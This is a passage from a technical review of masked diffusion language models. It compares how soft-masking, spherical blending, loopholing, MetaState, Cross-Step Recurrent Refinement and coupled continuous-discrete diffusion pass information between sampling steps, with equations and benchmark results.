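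Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpolation*, object to how soft-masking mixes vectors. They measured the embeddings of the same 169-million-parameter model and found that rare and common tokens have embeddings of almost the same length. The average embedding of the top three guesses also stayed about 73° from the mask embedding throughout training. They conclude that the embeddings lie close to the surface of a sphere. A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside, so the blend is shorter than any embedding the network has received.

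How much shorter the blend is depends on $\lambda$. For two vectors of equal length that are 73° apart, a blend with $\lambda = 0.5$ is about 20% shorter than either vector, and one with $\lambda = 0.3$ is about 16% shorter.

Nigam and colleagues' replacement, spherical soft-masking, stays on the surface. It scales the top-$k$ embeddings to length 1 and finds the direction $\mu$ with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to them. This average, called a Fréchet mean, has no closed formula, so they approximate it in three iterations. The method then moves from the mask's direction $\hat{m}$ toward $\mu$ along the arc between them:

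$$s = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,\hat{m} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\mu,$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between $\hat{m}$ and $\mu$. Multiplying $s$ by the length of the original mask embedding gives the input to the next step. The formula for $\lambda$ and the two-pass training stay the same.

To compare the methods, Nigam and colleagues continued training a released checkpoint for 7,000 steps with either no feedback, straight-line blending or spherical blending. They report averages over three seeds, except at 512 steps, where they used one.

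| Steps for 1,024 tokens | MAUVE: none / straight / spherical | Generative perplexity: none / straight / spherical |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0086 / 0.0091 / 0.0117 | 87.25 / 82.58 / 72.50 |
| 128 | 0.0116 / 0.0148 / 0.0189 | 73.15 / 69.07 / 59.76 |
| 256 | 0.0176 / 0.0231 / 0.0354 | 66.18 / 62.46 / 53.73 |
| 512 | 0.0199 / 0.0264 / 0.0412 | 63.43 / 59.46 / 51.01 |

Spherical blending had the best generative perplexity at every budget and seed. It also had the highest average MAUVE score, but all the MAUVE scores were close to zero, and the confidence intervals for the two kinds of blending often overlapped. Neither kind improved training perplexity, which was 24.20 without feedback, 24.32 with straight-line blending and 24.24 with spherical blending. Hersche and colleagues saw a clear improvement over their control, but they measured it after 100,000 updates, so Nigam and colleagues' results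 describe an early stage of learning.

At the end of training, the average $\lambda$ was 0.030 with straight-line blending and 0.056 with spherical blending. Nigam and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies more on feedback when its geometry is right. These averages are compatible with the value near 1 that Hersche and colleagues report, because that value is the ceiling $\omega_s$, which $\lambda$ approaches only at very certain positions. A model with a ceiling near 1 can have a small average $\lambda$ if most of its masked positions are uncertain.

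These small averages also weaken the geometric explanation. At $\lambda = 0.030$, a straight-line blend is only about 2% shorter than the mask embedding and turns it by about 1.7°, whereas the spherical blend at $\lambda = 0.056$ turns it by about 4.1°. The spherical model may therefore do better because it receives more feedback, not because the feedback stays on the sphere. However, a few confident positions could have weights much larger than the average, and the shortening would matter more there. The experiment did not include a straight-line blend stretched back to the mask's length, which would help separate these explanations.

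### Giving uncertain positions more weight

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, apply a similar idea to larger models and longer reasoning. Their method, Residual Context Diffusion, averages the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and mixes the result into each retained mask. The mixing weight is the entropy divided by its maximum possible value:

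$$\tilde{e} = (1-\alpha)\,m + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j v_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{H(p)}{\log V},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. This reverses soft-masking's rule, because an uncertain position now receives more feedback than a certain one. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the "tea" and "coffee" example would get a weight between 0.11 and 0.21, depending on how the last 0.10 of probability is spread. A nearly certain prediction would get almost nothing.

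Hu and colleagues argue that uncertain positions carry more of the information that shapes later steps. But the flatter a distribution is, the closer its average embedding comes to the average of the whole vocabulary, which carries little information about any particular word. The two rules may also differ less in practice than they seem to, because these models commit a token once its probability passes a threshold, such as 0.85, which leaves few nearly certain positions masked.

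Hu and colleagues also train their model differently from soft-masking. They worried that a model learning to produce and use its own feedback at the same time would be unstable, so they first fine-tune a reference model and freeze it, then use its predictions to build the blends while the main model trains. During generation, the main model uses its own predictions from the previous step. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens these predictions so that their entropy resembles what the model saw in training.

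The main tests used SDAR, a family of models that write text in blocks and finish each block before starting the next. Hu and colleagues trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens of mathematical reasoning for five epochs, with a 1.7-billion-parameter reference model. They trained control models on the same data without feedback. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model with blocks of 64 tokens.

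| Benchmark | Control | Control, 8 epochs | Residual Context Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.87% | 84.61% | 86.05% |
| MATH500 | 64.20% | 68.00% | 74.40% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.08% | 8.96% | 18.75% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.79% | 10.83% | 16.04% |

The longer control matters because the reference model adds up to 50% to training compute. Training the control for 60% longer closed some of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500, but little of it on AIME. On LLaDA, which isn't pretrained to generate text in blocks, accuracy rose from 75.74% to 78.09% on GSM8K and from 31.10% to 37.00% on MinervaMath.

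Residual Context Diffusion also kept its advantage when Hu and colleagues compared the methods at similar speeds. At about 125 to 130 tokens per second, SDAR solved 59.82% of the MinervaMath problems with feedback and 50.82% without. On AIME, the method reached the control's best accuracy in a fifth to a quarter of the steps.

The first step has no earlier predictions to carry forward, so Hu and colleagues tried several substitutes. On MATH500, a random distribution gave 77.4%, zeros gave 75.6%, and predictions from the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter reference models gave 74.2% and 71.8%. One percentage point is only five problems, so the order may be partly luck, but informed guesses at the start evidently weren't necessary. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that better guesses make better feedback.

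### Blending without training, and tokens that stay soft

*Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) reports that a frozen model can also benefit from blended masks. Its method first runs the model several times on blends, without committing any tokens, until the predictions stop changing much. It then commits tokens one at a time and keeps blending at the positions that remain open. On Dream-Instruct-7B, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.9% on HumanEval and from 38.6% to 41.8% on MATH500. Blending therefore does not always cause the drop that Hersche and colleagues found at one token per step, although the two experiments used different settings.

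When Gaussian noise of similar size replaced the blends, HumanEval accuracy fell to 49.2% or lower, so random changes to the mask embedding do not produce the gain. The method's speedups of up to 10.6 times come mainly from stopping once the predictions settle. In an ablation without early stopping, the method was at most 1.2 times as fast as ordinary decoding.

*Latent Refinement Decoding* weights the feedback by $r_f\,(1 - H(p)/\log V)$, where $r_f$ is the maximum weight. Like soft-masking, this gives more feedback to positions where the model's prediction is more certain. Accuracy collapsed when $r_f$ was 1, because most of the mask embedding then disappeared.

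This collapse casts doubt on a test that Hu and colleagues used to justify favoring uncertain positions. They compared several weighting rules on a model trained without feedback, and $\alpha = H(p)/\log V$ did better than $1 - H(p)/\log V$. But the second rule, which failed at $r_f = 1$, replaces most of the mask at nearly every position, so it may have lost because it added too much feedback rather than because it favored confident positions.

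*Beyond Hard Masks* (2026) goes further than soft-masking by also delaying the choice of tokens. In its method, EvoToken, a position that the sampler selects loses its share of the mask embedding but remains a blend of likely tokens. The choice of token can still change until every position in the block has reached this state. Each position then takes the token that had the highest confidence at any step since its selection.

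Training follows the same process for several consecutive steps and computes a loss at each, which is closer to real generation than two passes at a single noise level. With LLaDA-Instruct-8B and one step per token, average accuracy on Countdown was 39.45%, compared with 24.74% for a control fine-tuned on the same data. With a quarter as many steps, the scores were 17.06% and 12.50%, but the model without fine-tuning scored 16.41%.

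### What reaches the next step

For each retained mask, soft-masking passes $k$ token identities and $k$ independent numbers. The blend has $k+1$ weights, including the mask's, but they add up to 1, so one follows from the rest. In the example with "tea", "coffee" and "milk", the next step receives a mixture of three known tokens in proportions that reflect how likely each was. With $k = 1$, it receives one token and one number. The rest of the vocabulary has an effect only through the entropy, which helps set $\lambda$.

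With GPT-2's vocabulary, three token identities carry at most 47 bits, and the numbers add more. At the end of the step, the model still discards the hidden state that produced the predictions, along with the runners-up at every position it fills.

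## Loopholing and its successors: passing the network's hidden state

Loopholing passes on the hidden state that soft-masking discards. Jo and colleagues proposed it in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. Each sampling step still passes its tokens and masks to the next, but it also passes the network's final hidden state at every position.

### One step of loopholing

Let $z_t$ be the token or mask at a position, $E$ the embedding lookup and $h_t$ the vector carried over from the previous step. A loopholing step computes

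$$e_t = E(z_t) + \mathrm{LN}(h_t), \qquad h_s = f(e_t, t), \qquad x_\theta = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(h_s)\big),$$

where $f$ is the transformer, which mixes information across positions, and $g$ is the last layer. The sampler draws $z_s$ from $x_\theta$ by the usual rule, and the next step receives both $z_s$ and $h_s$. At the first step, $h$ is zero.

LN stands for layer normalization, which rescales a vector so that its numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In the OpenWebText model, Jo and colleagues set the scales and shifts to zero at the start of training, so the carried vector had no effect until the model learned to use it. For vectors of 768 numbers, this layer has only 1,536 parameters.

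In the "She drank black coffee" example, step 1 commits "She" at position 1 and leaves position 2 masked. Step 2 receives the mask embedding at position 2, plus the normalized hidden state that gave "drank" a probability of 0.38 and "read" 0.33. At position 1, it receives the embedding of "She" plus the state that gave "She" 0.46 and "He" 0.41. Unlike soft-masking, loopholing therefore carries information about committed tokens as well as retained masks.

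Loopholing still samples tokens at every step, as *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (2026) points out. The Loopholing paper's subtitle calls the method a "deterministic bypass" of the sampling wall, but "deterministic" describes only the second path, which runs alongside the sampled tokens.

### Why the hidden state and not the distribution

Jo and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of the predicted distribution, but they pass $h_s$ instead because it is much smaller. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a distribution takes more than 50,000 numbers per position, compared with 768 for the hidden state. Little is lost, because the last layer computes the distribution from $h_s$ alone, although layer normalization removes the vector's mean and length. In exact arithmetic, the hidden state can usually be recovered from the distribution too, since 50,000 probabilities are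 enough to determine 768 numbers. But two quite different hidden states can give nearly the same probabilities, and the next step can use those differences too.

An averaged token embedding, as in Residual Context Diffusion, has 768 numbers, the same as the hidden state, but depends only on the distribution. *Loopholing All the Way* (Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a loopholing model that uses uniform noise, meaning that it starts from random tokens instead of masks. When the model was trained to solve GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs, the averaged embedding raised accuracy from 34.5% to 38.7%. On OpenWebText it made generative perplexity worse, so the better choice seems to depend on the task.

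### Training on one step at a time

Loopholing uses two-pass training, and the second pass receives the first pass's hidden state, $h^0$. With the linear schedule, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,z_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\ z_t^i = m} -\log \big\langle x_\theta^i\big(z_t,\ \mathrm{sg}[h^0],\ t\big),\ x^i \big\rangle\right],$$

where sg marks the stop-gradient, which keeps gradients out of the first pass.

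In the main models, 90% of training examples use both passes, and the rest use ordinary masked training. The exact share matters little. On the One Billion Word dataset, perplexity was 25.95 when 90% of examples used two passes, 26.34 when all of them did and 26.88 when only 10% did, compared with 27.60 for the ordinary model.

Jo and colleagues report that training takes about 30% longer, as expected. Computing gradients takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step is equivalent to about 3 forward passes, and running one extra pass for nine examples out of ten adds an average of 0.9. Hersche and colleagues found that soft-masking roughly doubles training time, although it also needs only one extra pass.

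Jo and colleagues compare loopholing to a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence item by item, updating a hidden state at each step. The carried vector corresponds to the hidden state, and the sampled tokens correspond to outputs fed back as inputs. A recurrent network normally trains by running through the whole sequence, whereas loopholing trains at a single random time.

This shortcut makes training differ from generation. In training, the carried vector always comes from a pass that received zeros. In generation, from the third step on, it comes from a pass that received an earlier carried vector. Even so, the model's text improved the longer Jo and colleagues let the state accumulate.

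Jo and colleagues also tried to close the gap by fine-tuning a finished model for 10,000 updates on longer chains that included the sampling between steps. Gradients could flow back as far as the second pass. Generative perplexity rose from 49.13 to 83.08 with three passes and to 60.07 with four. They suspect that the stop-gradient makes the model robust, because the second pass has to work with whatever vector it receives. Without it, the model may learn to shape the vectors and depend on patterns that don't recur in generation. The test was short and began from a model trained with the stop-gradient, so it is weak evidence about training on longer chains from the start.

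### Perplexity and generated text

Jo and colleagues trained models with 169 million parameters for a million updates, with and without loopholing. The models in the "masked" columns build on the ordinary model of Sahoo and colleagues, and those in the "uniform" columns build on a uniform-noise model, which can revise every token at every step.

| | Masked, standard | Masked, loopholing | Uniform, standard | Uniform, loopholing |
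|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test perplexity, One Billion Word | 27.60 | 25.95 | 31.11 | 29.21 |
| Test perplexity, OpenWebText | 23.05 | 21.90 | 25.51 | 23.82 |
| Generative perplexity, 32 steps | 198.72 | 248.02 | 95.90 | 75.55 |
| Generative perplexity, 128 steps | 125.04 | 83.10 | 80.39 | 45.47 |
| Generative perplexity, 1,024 steps | 108.94 | 49.13 | 73.95 | 28.76 |
| Generative perplexity, 2,048 steps | 107.20 | 44.51 | 75.45 | 25.06 |

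As with soft-masking, the improvement in test perplexity comes from a second pass over the same masked text, with nothing carried from an earlier step. Since $h^0$ depends only on $z_t$, the resulting likelihood bound is valid for a model that runs two passes on each sequence and keeps no state afterward, but it doesn't apply to the model that generates text with a carried state.

Generative perplexity does test that model, and the gains on it are much larger. At 1,024 sampling steps, loopholing cut perplexity by 55% with masks and by 61% with uniform noise. The standard models hardly improved after 256 steps, while the loopholing models kept improving through 2,048. Training the ordinary masked model for twice as many updates barely lowered its perplexity, to 108.22.

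With only 32 steps, however, loopholing made the masked model worse. Each step fills 32 positions at once, and the carried state has few steps to develop. Soft-masking improved MAUVE even at 128 steps, but that was the fewest Hersche and colleagues tested, so it's unclear whether their method has the same weakness at 32.

The uniform-noise model with loopholing also beat an autoregressive model, which scored 34.40. Some of this advantage may come from less varied text. At 1,024 steps, the uniform-noise model's sentence entropy was 5.418, compared with 5.573 for the autoregressive model and 5.442 for human text. In the masked model, loopholing lowered entropy from 5.637 to 5.545, closer to that of human text, so repetition probably doesn't explain its halved perplexity. Jo and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge the texts, and it rated those produced with loopholing as more consistent and natural.

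Loopholing raised accuracy from 40.46% to 52.40% on a standard benchmark where the model supplies the last word of a passage. On six standard multiple-choice benchmarks, where the model only ranks given answers by likelihood, it raised scores on three and lowered them on three, mostly by about a point or less.

Jo and colleagues also added loopholing to an ordinary masked model that had already been trained. Its generative perplexity fell from 108.94 to 78.31 after 10,000 further updates and to 51.51 after 200,000, close to that of a model trained with loopholing from the start. The method did almost nothing for an autoregressive model, whose generative perplexity went from 34.40 to 34.21. They argue that an autoregressive model discards only one distribution per step, while a diffusion model discards one for every open position.

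### Arithmetic, Sudoku and school mathematics

For reasoning tasks, Jo and colleagues added loopholing to the Multi-Granularity Diffusion Model, a masked diffusion model designed for puzzles. In Countdown, the model must combine four or five given numbers to reach a target. Game of 24 uses four numbers, and the target is always 24. The table shows success rates for the standard model first, then for the model with loopholing.

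| Task | 6 million parameters | 85 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, four numbers | 45% → 56.3% | 86.5% → 94.4% |
| Game of 24 | 12% → 28% | 47% → 63% |
| Countdown, five numbers | 5.9% → 10.3% | 35.7% → 41.3% |

These figures are lower than those in earlier work on the same model because Jo and colleagues rejected solutions that used numbers not in the puzzle. Under the older, looser rules, loopholing still scored higher on every task at both sizes.

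Both kinds of model trained for the same number of epochs, so the loopholing models used more compute. Deschenaux and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on loopholing, later ran a stricter comparison in which the loopholing models trained for fewer updates to offset the extra pass. On Sudoku puzzles with 30 of 81 digits filled in, loopholing raised accuracy from 30.2% to 87.5% with masks and from 58.4% to 91.0% with uniform noise. On GSM8K, it raised the uniform-noise model's accuracy from 17.2% to 34.5%. These gains are larger than those on Countdown, and extra training compute can't explain them.

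Deschenaux and colleagues then developed LAW, a method in which the model starts from random tokens, passes only a continuous vector from step to step, and samples tokens once, at the end. The model solved 35.8% of GSM8K problems when that vector was the expected embedding, but fewer than 1.5% when it was the hidden state. The expected embedding lies among the token embeddings that the network has learned to process, but a hidden state need not. Loopholing seems to avoid this problem because its input always includes the token's own embedding.

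### What loopholing costs

Loopholing adds almost nothing to generation time, but it needs more memory to hold a second vector at every position. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously derived the method within the diffusion framework. The standard theory gives the probability of moving from one token sequence to the next, but loopholing makes that probability depend on a vector that the theory doesn't include.

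The loopholing experiments used small models. The largest had 424 million parameters, and after 100,000 training updates, loopholing lowered its test perplexity from 22.49 to 20.20 and its generative perplexity from 85.62 to 40.10. At the same number of updates, loopholing lowered the 169-million-parameter model's test perplexity only from 27.20 to 26.14, so the benefit did not shrink with size over this small range. Two later designs carry hidden states in models roughly twenty times larger, where training everything from scratch would take a great deal of compute.

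### MetaState: a memory that belongs to no position

Xia and colleagues introduced MetaState in March 2026. It adds a small memory beside an existing model, whose weights stay frozen during training. They used LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B as the base models.

The memory consists of 64 slots, each a vector of 1,024 numbers. A slot does not correspond to any word or position in the text. The number of slots also stays the same whether the text has 100 tokens or 1,000, so the modules have to compress what the model has computed instead of storing it position by position. Three modules connect the memory to the frozen model at each denoising step:

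1. The Injector writes the memory into the model's input. For each text position it computes attention over the 64 slots and adds the result to that position's embedding, so different positions can receive different information from the same memory.
2. The frozen model runs as usual and predicts the masked tokens.
3. The Mixer reads the model's final hidden states. It works in the opposite direction from the Injector, computing attention from each slot over all the text positions.
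4. The Updater merges the new reading into the old memory.

The Updater is a gated recurrent unit, a standard component of recurrent networks. If $s_t$ is the old content of a slot and $\tilde{s}_t$ is a proposed replacement, the new content is

$$s_{t-1} = (1 - u_t)\odot s_t + u_t \odot \tilde{s}_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies number by number and the gate $u_t$ contains values between 0 and 1. Where the gate is near 0, the slot keeps its old value, and where it is near 1, the slot takes the new one. Loopholing has no such gate. It replaces the whole carried vector at every step, so old information survives only if the network copies it forward.

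The modules must learn what to keep over several steps, so Xia and colleagues could not train them with two passes on a single masked text. Instead, they start from a fully masked answer, run one pass to fill the memory, and then run four more. After each of these four, they reveal some of the correct tokens, in random order and in batches of random size. The loss covers all four passes, and gradients flow back through the memory from later passes to earlier ones.

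Letting gradients flow between steps during training hurt loopholing but helped MetaState, where blocking them lowered average accuracy from 53.6% to 52.1%. Deschenaux and colleagues report that these gradients also helped Relay and PUMBA, two other methods that carry hidden states, but cut the GSM8K accuracy of their own method, LAW, from 42.2% to 20.2%. During training, MetaState, Relay and PUMBA all reveal correct tokens between passes, while Jo and colleagues' loopholing experiments used tokens sampled from the model and LAW reveals no tokens. This difference might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested it.

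### MetaState's gains and their controls

The modules add about 50 million parameters, roughly 0.6% of the backbone. Xia and colleagues trained them for two to three hours on two H200 GPUs, using 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives accuracy without and with MetaState. "Base" models are trained only to predict text, and "instruct" models are trained further to follow instructions.

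| Benchmark | Dream-7B base | Dream-7B instruct | LLaDA-8B base | LLaDA-8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.7 → 76.7 | 74.8 → 78.1 | 67.4 → 77.9 | 78.5 → 79.5 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 → 46.4 | 45.0 → 46.6 | 28.8 → 37.0 | 36.8 → 37.8 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 → 59.2 | 56.1 → 59.8 | 33.5 → 39.6 | 37.2 → 39.6 |
| MBPP | 52.6 → 53.6 | 51.0 → 55.0 | 25.6 → 33.0 | 26.0 → 32.2 |

The average gain is 4.5 percentage points, with 6.2 for the base models and 2.9 for the instruct models. The larger figure is harder to interpret because the base models may have benefited simply from seeing instructions and answers. One possible sign of this is that, with the same confidence threshold for filling positions, MetaState reduced the passes Dream's base model needed per problem from 156 to 79, close to the instruct model's number. The instruct models took slightly more passes with MetaState than without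 it.

Xia and colleagues tested only the instruct models for the effect of the training data. They trained small adapters inside each model on the same 50,000 examples, without a memory. Average accuracy on GSM8K and HumanEval rose from 61.7% to 62.4% with the adapters and to 64.3% with MetaState. The data alone therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain on these tests. Some individual gains are also too small to rely on. LLaDA's instruct model improved on GSM8K by an average of 0.76 points over repeated runs, less than the variation between runs.

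How the memory reaches the text matters. When Xia and colleagues replaced the Injector with a network of equal size that added the same vector to every position, average accuracy for the instruct models fell from 53.6% to 51.0%, close to the 50.7% of the unmodified models. So although the slots have no position, the model benefits only if each position can read different information from them.

LLaDA's instruct model relied on the memory far more than Dream's did. When the previous memory was erased before every step, Dream kept about 2.5 of its 3.2 points of average gain, but LLaDA did much worse than it had without MetaState, dropping to 62.6% on GSM8K.

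MetaState helped most when Dream had to fill large stretches of text at once. In these tests both models wrote in blocks, as SDAR does. With 32-token blocks, MetaState raised the instruct model's GSM8K accuracy by 3.3 points. With 128-token blocks, it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 74.8%. The trend did not continue to 256-token blocks, where the model did poorly with or without MetaState.

A smaller test of MetaState bears on the vanishing answers that Wang and colleagues described. On a subset of GSM8K, LLaDA's instruct model reached the correct answer at some step in 79% of problems, with or without MetaState, but the share that still had the correct answer at the end rose from 63% without it to 66% with it. In these problems, the memory seems to have helped the model keep correct answers rather than find more of them.

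MetaState can also run alongside blended masks. The blending from *Latent Refinement Decoding* raised the instruct models' average from 50.7% to 52.6%. MetaState alone reached 53.6%, and the two together reached 54.0%, so the memory apparently already supplies most of what the blends provide.

During generation, the modules add 14–15% to the time per text and less than 1% to peak memory use. Training takes more compute and memory than would be expected from the parameter count, because each update runs the full 8-billion-parameter model five times and stores intermediate results for the gradients.

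### Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement: attending to the last step

In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) first examined what happens to hidden states during ordinary generation. They ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct on the first ten GSM8K test problems, generating 128 tokens in 64 steps, and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

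The final hidden states of consecutive steps had an average similarity of about 0.96 to 0.99, compared with an average of 0.93 between neighboring layers within a step. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the previous step's final state is a good starting point for the next one.

Ten problems is a small sample, but Xia and colleagues found similar values, between 0.97 and 0.98, on two sets of 128 problems with both LLaDA and Dream. The high similarity is harder to interpret, partly because Zhong and colleagues' average includes the prompt and the tokens already filled in. Those inputs don't change between steps, so much of the similarity is expected. Also, if the network computes nearly the same state from the tokens alone, the sampling wall destroys less information than it appears to, and carrying the state forward may mostly save computation.

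Zhong and colleagues also removed parts of the network to see where its predictions take shape. On the same ten problems, accuracy was 70% with the whole network and averaged 60.9% with one of its 32 blocks removed. Removing the first self-attention layer, where each position first takes in information from the others, did far more damage than removing any other. They added the carried state directly after this layer.

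Their method, Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement, stores the final hidden states $M$ of all positions from the previous step. In the next step, let $A$ be the network's state after its first self-attention layer. A new cross-attention layer uses $A$ to look up information in $M$, and the network continues with

$$\tilde{A} = A + \alpha\,\mathrm{Attn}(A, M),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the connection. In loopholing, a position directly receives only its own previous vector. Here it can draw on the previous vectors of every position, including its own. At the first step $M$ is empty and the model runs unchanged.

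Training uses two consecutive denoising passes, and the model fills in one token between them. This resembles generation more closely than loopholing's two passes over the same text. Unlike in loopholing, the loss includes the predictions from both passes. As in loopholing, a stop-gradient keeps gradients out of the earlier pass. Zhong and colleagues trained the new layer, along with adapters in the rest of the network, on S1K, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions. Training only the new layer produced smaller gains in most settings.

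S1K teaches the model to reason at length, so the fairest comparison is with a control fine-tuned on the same data for the same number of updates. The table gives accuracy for LLaDA-8B with 256-token answers and one step per token. SVAMP is another set of short arithmetic word problems.

| Model | Method | Countdown | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Unmodified | 11.72% | 64.75% | 80.33% |
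| Base | Fine-tuned control | 14.84% | 71.34% | 82.33% |
| Base | Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement | 21.88% | 79.23% | 82.67% |
| Instruct | Unmodified | 21.48% | 78.62% | 86.67% |
| Instruct | Fine-tuned control | 25.39% | 83.24% | 88.67% |
| Instruct | Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement | 29.30% | 83.47% | 89.00% |

The method improved on the unmodified models in all six cases. It also clearly outperformed the control, fine-tuning alone, on Countdown and on GSM8K with the base model. On SVAMP, and on GSM8K with the instruct model, fine-tuning alone produced nearly the whole gain. Zhong and colleagues report no such control for their largest improvement, from 16.68% to 37.38% on GSM8K with the base model and 128-token answers.

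Zhong and colleagues also tried four values of $\alpha$ and reported the best for each setting, which raises the scores a little. Most of the gains remained with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, but at half the step budget the instruct model no longer improved on SVAMP, and its gain on GSM8K with 128-token answers shrank from 2.27 to 1.36 points.

On the HumanEval programming benchmark, the instruct model's score rose from 37.20% to 43.90% with 256 tokens, again without a fine-tuned control. The new layer adds 0.82% to the parameters and 3.8% to generation time, which is less overhead than MetaState adds. Most other choices of layers for taking and inserting the carried state also improved on the unmodified model, and some did better than the combination used in the main tests.

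### The size and place of the carried state

Loopholing and Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement both carry one full-width vector per position, so their carried state grows with the length of the text, while MetaState's does not. The last column gives the total carried state for a sequence of 1,024 positions.

| Design | Carried from step to step | Total numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholing, 169 million parameters | 768 numbers per position | 786,432 |
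| Loopholing, 424 million parameters | 1,024 numbers per position | 1,048,576 |
| Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement, LLaDA-8B | 4,096 numbers per position | 4,194,304 |
| MetaState, LLaDA-8B or Dream-7B | 64 slots of 1,024 numbers | 65,536 |

MetaState's memory is only as large as the hidden states of 16 positions in LLaDA. Still, all of these designs can carry far more information than soft-masking's blends, though the models may not use all of that capacity.

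In the two designs with a vector per position, each vector can also be matched to a word, because the model's last layer turns it into the prediction for that position. A MetaState slot can draw on the whole text and influence any part of it, so its place in the memory does not show which words it concerns.

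## Coupled diffusion: denoising a continuous vector alongside each token

Coupled diffusion corrupts a text in two forms at once, as tokens and as vectors, and trains one network to restore both. The vector is therefore part of what the model generates, whereas Loopholing and its successors carry a vector that the network computed while making its predictions. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, CCDD, first released in October 2025 and published at ICML 2026.

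### Gaussian diffusion on vectors

Masking removes a token all at once, but a vector can lose information gradually. Let $y_0$ be a clean vector and $\epsilon$ a vector of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noisy vector at time $t$ is

$$y_t = a_t\, y_0 + b_t\, \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1,$$

where $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises. The network reads $y_t$ and predicts the noise, and training minimizes the squared error $\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon\|^2$. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean vector, because $\hat y_0 = (y_t - b_t\hat\epsilon)/a_t$. To move to a slightly earlier time $s$, the sampler mixes the two estimates again with less noise:

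$$y_s = a_s\, \hat y_0 + b_s\, \hat\epsilon.$$

Suppose one coordinate of the clean vector is 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and $a_t = b_t = 0.707$. The network then receives 0.212. If it predicts noise of −0.4, its estimate of the clean value is 0.7. With $a_s = 0.866$ and $b_s = 0.5$, the next step receives 0.406. The network makes a new estimate at every step, so the 0.7 can still change. Some samplers also add fresh noise each time.

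When a position could plausibly hold either "tea" or "coffee", the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average of the two tokens' vectors. Early in generation, $\hat y_0$ therefore resembles the blends used in soft-masking.

### Two noising processes and one network

In CCDD, a frozen text encoder turns the clean text into one vector per position. Tokens and vectors then receive noise independently. With $x$ for the clean tokens and $z_t$ for the partly masked ones, as before,

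$$q(z_t, y_t \mid x, y_0) = q(z_t \mid x)\; q(y_t \mid y_0).$$

Zhou and colleagues mask each token with probability $t$ and usually set $a_t = \sqrt{1-t}$. At $t = 0.5$, about half the tokens are masked, while every vector, including those at visible tokens, is half signal and half noise by variance. A masked position therefore still carries a little information about its content.

One network reads both sequences and has two outputs, a distribution over tokens and an estimate of the noise in the vectors. Each output drives its own update:

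$$p_\theta(z_s, y_s \mid z_t, y_t) = p_\theta(z_s \mid z_t, y_t)\; p_\theta(y_s \mid z_t, y_t).$$

The tokens follow the ordinary unmasking rule and the vectors follow the Gaussian one. Each update uses the current tokens and vectors but not the other update's result, so the two can disagree. The sampler might commit "coffee" while the vector at that position moves toward "tea". At the next step, the network can correct the vector but not the token. Zhou and colleagues prove that updating the two separately introduces no error as the steps become infinitely small, but that a single step can't enforce every dependency between a new token and a new vector. The error is therefore greatest when there are few steps.

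The training loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma_{\text{vec}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vec}} + \gamma_{\text{tok}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}},$$

where the first term is the squared error on the vectors, the second is the cross-entropy on masked tokens, and both weights are normally 1. The noisy vectors come straight from the formula for $y_t$, so CCDD doesn't need two-pass training. The encoder has no role in generation, which starts from masks and pure noise.

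The Markov argument against carried states covers vectors computed from older tokens, so it doesn't apply to CCDD. CCDD's vector has its own noising process and, during training, contains evidence about the text that the visible tokens lack. During generation there is no clean text to provide that evidence, so the model has to create it from random noise.

The random starting vector can solve the "Harry Wars" problem by leading the network to an encoding of "Harry Potter" in one run and "Star Wars" in another. If the vectors encode one film before the sampler fills in either word, the sampler can draw the two words independently and still get a matching pair. This moves the difficulty from choosing the tokens to generating the vectors.

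### Vectors that are easy to generate or easy to decode

The simplest choice is a token's ordinary embedding, which is easy to turn back into a token. But these embeddings are isolated points, one for each entry in the vocabulary, and a Gaussian model has difficulty generating them exactly. A contextualized vector, taken from inside a pretrained language model, also depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in texts about rivers and about loans. Zhou and colleagues argue that contextualized vectors form a smoother target, but these vectors are harder to decode because the same token no longer has a fixed vector.

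CCDD measured the trade-off by training continuous models on vectors from different layers of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a text encoder. Vectors from the first layer, which are nearly plain token embeddings, gave the lowest decoding loss and the highest squared error. Those from the last layer gave a moderately low squared error and a higher decoding loss. CCDD uses the last layer, reduced to 32 numbers per position, and relies on the tokens to resolve the ambiguity in decoding.

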